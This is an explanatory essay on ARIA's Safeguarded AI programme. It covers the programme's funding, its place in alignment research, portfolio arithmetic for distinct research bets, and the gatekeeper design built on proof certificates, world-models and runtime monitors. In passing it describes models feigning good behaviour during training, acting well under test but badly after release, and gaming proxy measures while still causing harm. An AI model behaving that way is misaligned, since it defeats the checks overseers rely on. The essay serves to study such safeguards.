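# Is ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme a distinct bet in AI alignment?

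## What is Safeguarded AI, and where does it sit in alignment research?

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk science. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by "davidad", designed the programme and led it until spring 2026. He wanted to show that people could require a mathematical proof of safety before deploying an AI system, much as society requires safety engineering for aircraft and nuclear plants. Since late 2025, ARIA has steered the programme towards the nearer-term goal of having AI produce software along with proofs that the software is correct, starting with computer security.

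The programme raises a question about public money as well as a technical one. It belongs to alignment research, a field that already had its own forums, donors and plans. Dalrymple had published his own plan on one of those forums before he joined ARIA.

### Alignment and the work on it

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people want and avoid serious harm. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a February 2026 release from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), defines it in nearly the same words. Alignment is difficult because developers train large language models on enormous quantities of text instead of writing out the rules the models follow. What a model learns is stored in billions of numbers that developers cannot read as they would read a program. A model can therefore pass every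 check its developers thought of and still act badly in a situation they didn't foresee.

Most practical alignment work happens in post-training, the adjustments a company makes after a model's initial training on text. People or other models grade the model's answers, and further training reinforces the ones they prefer. Evaluators then ask the model a fixed set of questions and sample its replies to estimate how often it does something unsafe, while red teams of skilled users try to provoke the worst behaviour they can. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding document, Dalrymple (2024) pointed out that such tests can prove a model has a problem but give little confidence that it is safe, because users will phrase requests in ways nobody tried and build the model into larger programs nobody tested.

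Other researchers try to get round that weakness. Interpretability researchers look inside the model for the parts that correspond to concepts or plans, so that they need not judge it by its answers alone. Researchers in scalable oversight want people to be able to supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to check unaided, for instance by having one model criticise another's answer for a human judge. There is also a smaller body of theoretical work on what it means for a system to have goals, which goals a training process tends to produce, and what anyone could guarantee about either.

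Safeguarded AI draws on formal verification, a discipline older than all of these. Formal verification uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a system satisfies a stated property. For a program that sorts lists, this could mean proving that the output is in order for every possible list, rather than running the program on a thousand lists and checking the results. The proof covers only the stated property. If nobody specified that the program must keep duplicate entries, it can delete them and still pass.

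The best-known precedent for using such proofs against attackers is HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Nora Ammann, Dalrymple's successor, writes in the revised programme document, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that HACMS's verified components held up under sustained red-teaming on real systems, including a manned helicopter. She also concedes that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size, but she expects AI to make this less of an obstacle.

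The programme's tools, then, are closest to those of the theorists, but Dalrymple did not want to start from theory alone. He told the technology news site TNW, in *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024), that the large AI companies rely on finite samples and so cannot guarantee anything about behaviour after release, while a purely logical approach risks having to rebuild AI capabilities from scratch. He planned to use the companies' kind of model for its capabilities and mathematics to constrain it. The programme therefore depends on the kind of system it treats as untrustworthy, at least to find proofs.

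The programme's budget is large for alignment research. According to DSIT, the Alignment Project, an international grant fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute, had a little over £27 million for about 60 projects in February 2026. That is less than half of what ARIA set aside for Safeguarded AI alone. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reported that ARIA also backs the fund.

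### The rationalist and effective-altruist community

Much early alignment research developed outside universities, in a network centred on a few websites. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of machines smarter than humans, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a forum about clear reasoning; its regulars call themselves rationalists. The Alignment Forum is a companion site for technical posts. Effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good, have their own forum, and many came to rank advanced AI among the most important risks to reduce. "The rationalist and effective-altruist community" means this network and its allied funders, the largest of which is Open Philanthropy (called Coefficient Giving since late 2025).

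The network shaped the field largely because few others were interested. Through the 2000s and much of the 2010s, hardly any university department or public research council treated the control of future AI systems as a research subject. People posted their ideas, took criticism in the comments and applied to sympathetic donors. This gave unfashionable ideas a quick hearing, but an author's readers, colleagues and funders were often the same people, so a premise they all shared might go unchallenged.

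The field now extends beyond the network. AI companies employ their own alignment teams, and Computer Weekly lists Amazon Web Services, a Canadian research institute and an Australian government department among the Alignment Project's supporters, alongside dedicated AI safety funds. But many of the field's people and most of its vocabulary still come from the forums.

### ARIA and its three criteria

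Lucas Amin and Wichers, in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, trace the idea for ARIA to Cummings, then an adviser to Prime Minister Boris Johnson, who wanted a British version of DARPA. The UK government published its case for the agency in March 2021 in *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)*, which presented it as a complement to UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of science. Parliament passed the act creating ARIA in February 2022, and the agency formally came into being in January 2023, with £800 million to spend over five years.

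ARIA took its way of allocating funding from the American model. A conventional research council invites proposals and has panels of experts rank them. At ARIA, a programme director defines a field of interest (an "opportunity space"), publishes a thesis about what could be achieved there, and then directs the review, selection and funding of projects to achieve it, as ARIA explains in *How we're working*. Directors typically serve three years, with a possible extension of two. According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), the short term is meant to make them drop failing projects and move the money to more promising ones. Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive since February 2026, worked within this model when she led HACMS at DARPA.

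Some have criticised this freedom. Amin and Wichers found that more than £50 million had gone to US technology companies and venture capital projects. ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding goes to teams based in the UK. In September 2026 the founding chair, Matt Clifford, stepped down after an MP raised a conflict of interest over his new job at the AI company Anthropic (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026).

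Both versions of ARIA's Safeguarded AI thesis open with three criteria for a programme. It should seek a scientific or technical capability that changes "the perception of what's possible or valuable", that could bring massive social and economic returns, and that is "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". We will only know later whether the programme meets the first two. The third commits ARIA to more than good research, because it implies that other funders, given the same idea, would probably not have achieved the same capability. We can examine that claim now because we know who the other funders are and how they tend to operate.

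### The programme and its dates

Under the original plan, an AI system would be deployed only after a "gatekeeper" had checked a proof that, according to a mathematical model of its surroundings, the system would stay within an agreed limit of risk. Dalrymple aimed to demonstrate this in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain, where full deployment might be worth billions of pounds. He hoped success would persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only behind such safeguards, which is why the programme was an alignment plan as well as a control engineering project.

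He divided the work into three technical areas (TAs). In the 2024 numbering, TA1 Scaffolding was to supply the modelling languages and the proof checker, TA2 Machine Learning was to supply the AI that would write models and find proofs, and TA3 Applications was to supply the demonstrations. Since 2026 there have been only two areas, TA1 Tooling and TA2 Applications, so "TA2" refers to Machine Learning in documents from before the change and to Applications in later ones.

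- December 2022: Dalrymple posted the Open Agency Architecture, the alignment plan from which the programme descends, on the Alignment Forum.
- February 2024: he published the first version of the programme thesis, having joined ARIA the year before. The public launch followed in April. In ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) the agency promised £59 million over four years and opened a first call worth £3.5 million.
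- July 2024: ARIA was due to tell applicants to that call, which was for mathematical theory, whether they had succeeded. The theory strand has 22 projects.
- April 2025: nine teams had funding in the original applications area, two of them under Oxford researchers, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).
- 28 November 2025: in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) Dalrymple explained why he had abandoned the machine-learning area shortly before applications closed. Frontier AI had advanced faster than he expected. The £18 million meant for that area went to tooling, and in the following months ARIA also dropped its planned second round of grid, supply-chain and similar applications in favour of cybersecurity.
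- April 2026: ARIA announced that Dalrymple had handed over to Ammann, who had worked on the programme from the start. He stayed on as technical adviser.
- May 2026: Ammann published the revised thesis.
- End of 2027: the programme is due to finish, about three and a half years after work began.

ARIA has spent more on security since the revised thesis came out. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, announces eight projects that share £22 million, with targets ranging from software for containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA has also opened a rolling call for more teams, who will work in eight-week sprints while a separate red team attacks what they build. The programme has moved from an opportunity space called "Mathematics for Safe AI" to one called "Trust Everything, Everywhere", a name that fits the new work better and no longer refers to alignment.

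### Two readings of the £59 million

On one reading, ARIA funded a bet that nobody else was making. Dalrymple argued in 2024 that most safety work takes the pretrained model as given and tries to improve its behaviour, and that such techniques cannot be relied on even in combination. If a future model behaved well during testing and badly afterwards, post-training, evaluations and red-teaming could all fail at once, because they all rely on samples of the model's behaviour. A proof would not fail in the same way, because a small trusted program can check it even if the AI that found it is untrustworthy.

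Dalrymple wrote that very little research money was going into guarantees of this kind because most people thought them impossible or too slow to be worth having. The government created ARIA to fill gaps like this. The agency also reached people whom the alignment forums mostly had not. Of the 22 theory projects in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list, 16 have a university team, and their subjects range from category theory to the semantics of probabilistic programs. The idea had also come up outside the forums. At the launch, TNW noted that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, had complained in 2023 that current training methods yield no quantitative safety guarantees. If the programme proves useful, it will be precisely when the rest of the field is struggling.

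In support of the other reading, Dalrymple's plan was on the Alignment Forum a month before ARIA formally existed, and ARIA says he has spent five years forming the vision behind the programme. ARIA hired him and let him turn that vision into a programme. Nora Ammann, the specialist who joined him and now holds his post, came from the same network. She announced on LessWrong that she was stepping down as director of PIBBSS, a research organisation on whose board she kept a seat, to work under "davidad" (Dalrymple). A state agency with £800 million and a mandate to look where others had not thus took the programme's plan and both its directors from a community whose own donors had a record of funding speculative theory.

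The plan also inherits some of that community's premises, chiefly that AI could soon become powerful enough to endanger humanity and that a technical safeguard is a large part of the answer. If those premises are wrong, the proof-based programme is misguided, and so are neighbouring programmes. The events of 2025 strengthen the view that ARIA enlarged an existing bet rather than adding a new one. Dalrymple gave up the machine-learning area because he expected many of the capabilities it was meant to develop to arrive "soon by default", meaning that someone else would fund them.

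The readings answer different questions, so each can be partly right. A plan that began on a forum may rest on technical assumptions that the forum's other plans do not share. Even if no other plan resembles it, another funder may have been ready to support it.

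## What would make one alignment bet distinct from another?

Nobody knows yet which alignment agenda will work, so a sensible funder wants a set of agendas in which at least one has a good chance. What a new agenda adds to the set depends on its own prospects and on how the others fare in the cases where it works:

*added chance = P(new agenda succeeds) × P(all the others fail, given that the new one succeeds)*

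An agenda "succeeds" here if it would be enough by itself to keep advanced AI acceptably safe. Plenty of research is useful without meeting that standard, for instance because other agendas use its tools, and the formula doesn't count such help. But it does match what people usually mean by a distinct bet, which is an approach that could work if the others fail.

### The arithmetic of a second bet

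Suppose two agendas each have a 20% chance of success. (Nobody has measured such chances, so all the percentages for agendas here are invented.) If the two are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, which leaves a 36% chance that at least one succeeds. The second agenda adds 16 percentage points, which is its own 20% chance times the 80% chance that the first fails.

If two agendas each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 36% minus 16 percentage points times the correlation between their outcomes. It is 28% at a correlation of 0.5 and 20% at a correlation of 1, when the agendas always succeed or fail together and the second does not improve the odds.

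In practice, two agendas' chances of success are often correlated because both need the same assumption to be true. Suppose that assumption is 50% likely to be true, and each agenda has a 40% chance of success if it is. Each agenda then has a 20% chance overall, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 50% × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), or 32%, compared with 36% if they were independent. The difference is fairly small because each agenda can still fail for reasons of its own. If the assumption is only 25% likely to be true and each agenda has an 80% chance if it is, each still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds drops to 24% because most of the risk comes from the shared assumption.

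| Two imaginary agendas, 20% each | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| They never succeed together | 40% |
| Independent | 36% |
| Shared assumption 50% likely, then 40% each | 32% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 28% |
| Shared assumption 25% likely, then 80% each | 24% |
| Correlation of 1 | 20% |

If a set of agendas already has a 36% chance of success, adding a third, independent agenda with a 5% chance raises the total by 3.2 percentage points (5% × 64%). An agenda with a 20% chance that succeeds only where the set already does would add nothing, yet reviewers who ranked the two by their chance of success would choose it.

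That example is deliberately extreme, though. The 20% agenda adds as much as the long shot if 16% of its successes fall where the rest of the set fails. So a weak agenda adds more than one with four times its chance of success only if the stronger one overlaps almost completely with the rest of the set.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies similar reasoning to real alignment techniques. It starts from "defence in depth", the engineering practice of using several safeguards so that one can fail without disaster. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

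Dung and Mai then check seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three are cheap and fit how companies already train models: learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, including AI capabilities that become extreme or advance in jumps, and a model that learns early in training to feign good behaviour. Six of the seven techniques are vulnerable to one condition, that a model generalises from its safety training in dangerous ways. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposal by Bengio and colleagues for a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.

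This is evidence of correlated failure, which happens when several approaches fail together because they rest on the same assumption or judgement, but it is too rough to treat as a measurement. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they don't estimate how likely each condition is. Two techniques that share five unlikely dangers may be less correlated than two that share one probable danger. Dung and Mai also list iterated amplification (in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs) as not prone to early deception in their table, but write in the text that it may be.

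Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour techniques whose failures are uncorrelated with those of other techniques, even over techniques that are individually more reliable. "Often" is about right, because a much less reliable technique is the better choice only when the other techniques' failures overlap heavily. They add that the techniques least exposed to the common dangers tend to be expensive or to produce less capable systems, so companies in a race have little reason to develop them, but a well-resourced public programme might. Even if a public programme pays for the research, developers still have to accept the loss of performance, and Dung and Mai count their unwillingness to do so as a way for a technique to fail. They say mathematical guarantees can fail in this way, and also because the formal definition of safety is too narrow.

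### Assumptions, judges, money and origin

People who call an agenda distinct may mean that it rests on different technical assumptions, that different people judged it, that nobody else would have funded it, or that it came from a different community. An agenda can be distinct in any one of these senses without being distinct in the others.

Technical assumptions bear most directly on the formula, because they determine when an agenda works. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) mapped some of the assumptions on which safety researchers differ. They disagree about whether advanced AI will resemble today's systems, so that experiments on current models carry over. They also disagree about whether people should define a concept such as harm explicitly or have the AI learn it from data, and whether the AI will be one unified agent or many separate parts that can check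 each other. Krakovna argued that a line of research is worthwhile if it helps cover the space of reasonable assumptions. For Safeguarded AI, one assumption to compare is that people can write down an adequate model of the world.

The judges matter because they decide which assumptions researchers can test. If one panel chose every agenda in a field and wrongly believed that a certain kind of mathematics could never scale, the agendas might differ in many ways, but none would test whether that mathematics can scale. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges this risk. Philanthropic funding for AI safety is concentrated in the organisation and its main partner, the foundation Good Ventures, and Coefficient Giving wants other donors to correct its blind spots. It admits that it was slow to act on its view that progress in AI was making technical safety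 work more valuable, and says it is glad that an independent fund was already paying for some of that work.

A new funder may still rely on the same people to judge projects. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI explains its $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project partly by the need for "uncorrelated work" in case today's dominant methods fail to scale. It also says that the grant creates no new selection process and only funds more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted. The Alignment Project says it deliberately chose areas that the AI safety community underrates, which is the right aim on this test. But UK AISI, the government institute that runs the project, lists among its expert advisers the head of Redwood Research, a group that Coefficient Giving has funded, as well as a computer scientist from Boston University. A state fund can thus look beyond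 the existing field and still take advice from it. A single funder can also draw on several people's judgments. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a funder that asks several recommenders for separate estimates of what each grant is worth.

Funding is counterfactual when nobody else would have paid for the work. Suppose ARIA funds the long shot that adds 3.2 points, and there was a 50% chance that someone else would have funded it equally well. ARIA's expected contribution is then 1.6 points, plus whatever the other donor achieves with the money it saves. Those savings can do some good, but Coefficient Giving estimates that it can usually point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as the next grant Good Ventures would make. It was seeking donors at the time, so the estimate deserves some caution. If it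 is roughly right, state money does much less good when it only frees up a large donor's budget than when it funds work that nobody else would.

Unlike the other three, origin cannot make an agenda fail. A proof is no less valid because its author first sketched the idea on LessWrong. Origin is still useful evidence because the forums' authors, readers and funders overlap so much. Someone who knows only that a plan came from the rationalist and effective-altruist community should therefore expect it to share more with that community's other plans. Once they have examined the plan's assumptions, who judges it and where else it could get money, they learn much less from its origin.

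Shared origin is some evidence that two plans will fail together, because no one can list every premise of a plan, and the premises a community never argues about are the hardest to spot. But the evidence is weak. Krakovna gives the example of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded and which is central to the rationalist community. She wrote that its research was controversial but useful to the portfolio, because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. Two university departments with no connection to LessWrong, meanwhile, can both assume that future AI will resemble today's, and both fail if it doesn't.

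### Dividing a research community

Philosophers of science worked on the portfolio problem well before alignment researchers took it up. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray images or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that an individual chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use them. Each chemist has chosen reasonably, but the community fails because only guesswork would have found the structure.

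Kitcher's chemists all belong to one community, and he wants some of them to try the other method. So a community can produce distinct bets by itself, though its members may all be drawn to the favourite method.

Kitcher writes the community's chance of success as p₁(n) + p₂(N − n) − P(both methods deliver), where n of the N researchers use the first method and the rest use the second. This differs from the earlier arithmetic only in that each method's chance of success now depends on how many people work on it. He sets the last term to zero to keep the algebra simple, which means the two methods never both succeed. This is the most favourable case for splitting the workforce (the 40% row in the table), although he says dropping the assumption gives qualitatively similar results.

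In one version, each additional researcher helps less than the one before. Suppose the first method would have a 40% chance of success with unlimited staff and the second 20%. With a moderate workforce, putting everyone on the better method might give 35%, while moving about a third of them to the other gives 39%. The first researchers on a neglected method can achieve more than the last ones on a crowded method, even if the neglected method is worse. (In Kitcher's notation, the figures use p(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn)) and kN = 2; splitting is best whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN.)

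In another version, a method makes little progress until it has a critical mass of people. A small community then does best to put everyone on the stronger method, because if it split, neither method would have enough people. A large community has enough people for both, but one person who switches alone achieves little, so nobody switches. Kitcher suggests that a laboratory director who can move a whole team at once may solve this. An ARIA programme director with tens of millions of pounds has a similar power, which is one argument for concentrating money on an unpopular plan instead of spreading it across small grants.

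Kitcher also hoped that ambition would spread researchers out, because anyone who wants a prize has a reason to avoid the crowded method. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, tested this by simulating 500 scientists choosing between an easier and a harder project, and found that it depends on how much the scientists know about each other's choices. Many took the harder project when they could all see what everyone else was doing, but none did when each could see only a small neighbourhood. With that limited view, they couldn't tell how crowded the easier project was and overestimated what they would add to it.

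This undermines the hope that a field will diversify without help, but not the case for diversifying. Muldoon and Weisberg say they agree with Kitcher that science is often right to hedge. If anything, their result strengthens the argument for a central funder, provided it really has an overview of the field.

A second dispute concerns how scientists should search for good ideas. In 2009 Weisberg and Muldoon published a model in which "mavericks", who avoid approaches that others have tried, greatly outperformed everyone else. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found that programming errors caused much of that advantage and showed that groups of identical scientists could do very well. They concluded that the benefit of diversity depends on features of the research landscape that may be unknowable. Thoma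 (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, also faulted the model's design, but built an alternative in which dividing the work helps, with one restriction.

These results count against any general rule that more mavericks mean more discoveries, but they are weaker evidence against the case for distinct bets. In one of the best-performing uniform groups that Alexander and colleagues built, every scientist follows the same rule, which makes them steer away from close neighbours. They end up in different places even though they think alike, as a single community of alignment researchers might.

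### When the probabilities are guesses

Muldoon and Weisberg raise a harder objection to all such arithmetic. Chemists who relied on phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release, never had any chance of explaining chemical reactions, because phlogiston doesn't exist. Those who thought that DNA carries heredity were right all along. A research programme's real chance of success is therefore zero or one, and any figure in between only reflects how people are willing to bet. Kitcher had defended his probabilities as an idealisation of rough judgements that scientists already make, such as that too many people are using one method. That is a fair defence of the reasoning, but it gives no reason to trust a particular number.

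An agenda that can succeed only when others do adds nothing to the chance that at least one succeeds, however promising it is. If two agendas are equally likely to work, the one more likely to work when the rest fail adds more, whether their chance is 1% or 60%. If one agenda has a 5% chance of working, a second, independent agenda with the same chance raises the overall chance to nearly 10%. If each has a 50% chance, the overall chance is 75%. A perfectly correlated second agenda adds nothing in either case.

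Independence is also worth more to someone who is pessimistic about the other agendas. The 5% long shot adds 4.5 percentage points to the overall chance of success if the other agendas have a 10% chance between them, but only half a point if they have a 90% chance. People who expect ordinary alignment methods to work can therefore agree with every technical claim about a new agenda and still see little reason to fund it.

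The comparison between an independent long shot and a stronger but overlapping agenda is much more sensitive to the probabilities assumed. If a set of agendas has a 36% chance of success, adding an independent long shot with a 5% chance helps more than adding an agenda with a 20% chance only if the set would also succeed in more than 84% of the cases where the 20% agenda does. If the long shot's chance is really 10%, the threshold falls to 68%; if it is 1%, the threshold rises to about 97%. No reviewer can reliably tell a 1% research agenda from a 10% one, or either from an agenda that is certain to fail. This is why Krakovna's condition that the assumptions be reasonable matters, as does her suggestion that grantmakers might hold a lottery among proposals that have passed a quality filter.

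## How was the original plan meant to guarantee that an AI system is safe?

Dalrymple wanted AI to do most of the work of proving an AI system safe, while people defined "safe" and a small program checked the proof. He called this safeguard a gatekeeper. ARIA has since dropped it as the programme's goal, but it was the part of the 2024 plan that looked least like other alignment work. How different it was depends on what the guarantee would have covered and what people would still have had to assume without proof.

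### What a test shows and what a proof would show

An evaluator who asks a language model 30,000 questions and finds no unsafe answer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers are unsafe, as long as users ask the same mix of questions. In practice, users may ask a different mix. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that evaluators spent several months testing ChatGPT, but users got round its precautions within a day of its release.

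Dalrymple wanted a guarantee of this form instead:

*for every initial condition C in a family I: P(the system's trajectory from C is unsafe) ≤ p*

An initial condition is a possible state of the surroundings when the system starts work. For a system that controls an electricity grid, it would include the current demand, the wind and the power lines out of service. A trajectory is everything that happens from then on. The family I is infinite, so nobody could test every member, but a proof can cover them all, as a proof about a sorting program covers every possible list.

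The word "every" also makes the guarantee stricter than an average. A model that always fails on one rare question can still have a high average score, and an attacker needs only that question. The guarantee applies the limit p separately to each starting point in the family, including the worst one an attacker could pick.

Tests have one advantage over the proof, because evaluators run the real system. The proof is about a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, so it is only as good as that description. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that proving safety at least requires people to write them down. They compare AI with bridges, saying that about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but that better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. But bridge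 engineers could check their theory against many real bridges, including some that had collapsed.

### How a system would get past the gatekeeper

ARIA has described the gatekeeper as an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. In Dalrymple's detailed plan, the gatekeeper is a whole procedure, in which a simple, conventional program makes the final decision to accept or reject a system.

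The grid controller was one of his candidate applications. Work on it would begin with several copies of a frontier model (one of the most capable general models of the day), each fine-tuned for a different job. Some copies would read scientific papers, spreadsheets and measurements, question the grid's engineers, and propose pieces of a world-model, a mathematical description of how the grid behaves and how the controller's actions affect it. The plan needs a world-model because the same command to open a switch can be harmless or deadly, depending on what the switch feeds. Another copy would discuss risks and benefits with the people affected and turn their conclusions into a specification, a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable.

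People would then review every proposed change, as programmers review each other's code. The proof checker takes the world-model as given and cannot catch mistakes in it, so Dalrymple wanted a modelling language that experts could read as easily as machines could. He also meant to keep the helper models at roughly human level, presumably so that reviewers could follow their work. The system behind the gatekeeper, however, could be far more capable than any person.

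A further copy would be trained as the controller, both to perform well and to behave in ways that are easy to prove things about. Meanwhile, another copy would search for a proof that the controller meets the specification. If it found conditions in which the controller breaks the specification, the training process could use them as new examples.

A successful search produces evidence called a proof certificate, which a small trusted program can check. Checking a proof is often much easier than finding one. For example, discovering that 8,633 is not a prime number takes some work, but anyone given the certificate "89 × 97" can confirm it in a minute without trusting whoever found it.

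Certificates for physical systems can work in a similar way. One version of the barrier certificate, a type on Dalrymple's list, is a function that gives every state of the grid a danger score of zero or more. Suppose the score is at most 0.0001 in every permitted starting state, at least 1 in every unsafe state, and never rises on average from one moment to the next. The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most 0.0001, because a score that doesn't rise on average has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of growing ten-thousandfold. The checker only has to confirm these properties of the score, without simulating the grid.

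Dalrymple and colleagues say that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code, which is short enough for programmers to formally verify. If the checker rejects a certificate, it returns an error message or a counterexample and the search continues. If it accepts, the operators may deploy the controller.

They would keep checking after that. In one design that Dalrymple cites, a fast verifier examines each action before the controller takes it and must certify that a simple backup controller could still very likely return the grid to a safe state afterwards. If the verifier can't certify this in time, the backup takes over immediately, a switch already covered by the previous step's certificate. Since every step preserves this fallback, a proof by induction can cover the whole run. The backup may run the grid inefficiently, but operators need it because they can't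 simply turn off the controller of a live grid or a moving car. A separate monitor would compare incoming measurements with the world-model and raise an alarm if the two diverged.

### A limit of one in 10,000

Dalrymple gives an example of what a specification might demand. In words and symbols, it is roughly this:

*P(there is a person v who comes to harm with the AI in control, and who would not have come to harm if the AI had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴*

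This probability is the share of random draws that fail. Each draw sets everything that nobody controls, such as the weather, equipment faults and people's habits. The world-model then runs twice under those same conditions, once with the AI in charge and once with the AI doing nothing. The draw fails if at least one person comes to harm in the first run but not in the second. The requirement is that fewer than 1 in 10,000 draws fail.

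The comparison makes the limit counterfactual, so it covers only harm that the AI causes, not accidents that would have happened anyway. The limit also involves some moral choices. A draw in which the controller injures one person counts the same as one in which it kills thousands. If the controller moves a blackout from one town to another and someone in the second town dies, the draw fails, even if the controller saved a hundred lives in the first. Doing nothing is also a very low standard for a grid that needs constant control. If inaction would black out the whole country, harm to anyone whom the blackout would also have harmed doesn't count against a careless controller.

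Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm that could deal with the last problem. It scores outcomes from 0 to 1 and sets a default score for the situation. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than the default and another action would have led to a better one. For the grid, the default could be what today's human operators achieve. Somebody still has to choose the default and score the outcomes, and the paper describes doing this in a complex world-model as a challenge, "to put it mildly".

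The limit also needs a time period. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per day adds up to about 3.6% over a year.

### When nobody knows the odds

The example specification needs a world-model that gives a probability for each combination of weather, faults and habits. Engineers may have good enough records to estimate these probabilities for well-studied equipment. In other cases they don't know the odds at all, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. For example, they might have no sound basis for estimating how likely millions of households are to ignore a new tariff during a freak cold spell. Dalrymple also argues against simply assuming some odds, because many spaces of possibilities have no natural probability measure, so even "treat everything as equally likely" has no definite meaning.

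A credal set deals with this by using many probability distributions at once. It is a convex set, which means that if it contains two distributions, it also contains every weighted average of them. The certified risk is the highest that any distribution in the set allows:

*certified bound = the maximum, over all distributions P in the set, of P(harm)*

Suppose engineers cannot decide between three models of a grid (the models and their numbers are invented). In the first, power lines fail independently, and the controller causes harm with a probability of 2 in 100,000. In the second, storms bring down several lines at once, and the probability is 6 in 100,000. In the third, rooftop solar panels also disconnect together when the voltage dips, and the probability is 9 in 100,000. The credal set contains all three models and every average of them. An average can't exceed the largest number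 in it, so the verifier only has to check the original three. The certified bound is 9 in 100,000, just within the limit of 1 in 10,000.

Suppose there is a fourth model that nobody thought of, in which a faulty update can switch off a million car chargers at once. Under this model, the controller causes harm with a probability of 3 in 1,000. If the grid really behaves like this, the risk is 33 times the certified bound. The proof contains no error and the checker was right to accept it, but the guarantee doesn't apply because it covers only the models in the set.

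If the engineers had included the fourth model, the bound would have been 3 in 1,000 and the gatekeeper would have rejected the controller. A single averaged distribution might have let it through. If the engineers gave the fourth model a weight of 1% and divided the rest equally among the others, the average risk would be 8.6 in 100,000, which is still within the limit. So a credal set protects against a model that people consider improbable only if they have thought to include it. But one outlandish model in the set could make every useful controller fail, so the reviewers have to decide which models are plausible enough to include, and they can't derive that decision mathematically.

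Credal sets are especially useful for describing people. A world-model that predicted human behaviour accurately would be very hard for people to understand and, as Dalrymple and colleagues observe, would itself be a kind of general AI. They suggest that the world-model instead list a range of things each person might do, and that the verifier require the system to be safe across that whole range. This keeps the model readable, but the wider the range, the harder it is to prove anything useful.

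The paper also shows how quickly a guarantee can weaken when the world-model might be wrong. If the model has a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and each step lasts a minute, this minimum is still 99.9% after a day but only 59% after a year. This is a good argument for another of the paper's suggestions, to certify a system for a short period and make it pass again before it continues.

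### The general framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has 17 authors, including Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. It presents Safeguarded AI as one of several research agendas with the same structure, which the authors call guaranteed safe AI. (They do not claim to have invented the structure.) Formally, a guaranteed safe system has four parts:

- a policy π, which chooses the system's actions on the basis of what it has observed and done so far;
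- a world-model m, which gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next, for each state of the world and each action;
- a specification ψ, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the policy and world-model together, such as the probability of harm;
- a verifier V, which calculates or estimates that number.

The system qualifies if the verifier's result is within a permitted range, such as below 10⁻⁴. Because m can give a different set for each state and action, the worst case may change from step to step. A verifier that allows for this could compute a higher bound than any single model of the grid would give.

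Dalrymple and colleagues then rank ways of building the world-model, specification and verifier by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-model (0–5) | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | Level 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | None needed; the proof covers every possible world |
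| Specification (0–7) | None | Level 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | Level 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | A sound bound on the risk, with a proof short enough for people to read |

How detailed the specification and world-model must be depends on the task. For an AI that translates programs from one language to another, the specification must require that the new program does the same as the old one and lacks certain security flaws. The world-model can be little more than a list of permitted inputs and of what an attacker can do. Guaranteeing that a chatbot never gives harmful advice is much harder, because whether advice does harm depends on a great many facts about the person who follows it. Developers could use a simpler measure that usually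 correlates with harm, but a capable system may find ways to satisfy the measure and still do harm.

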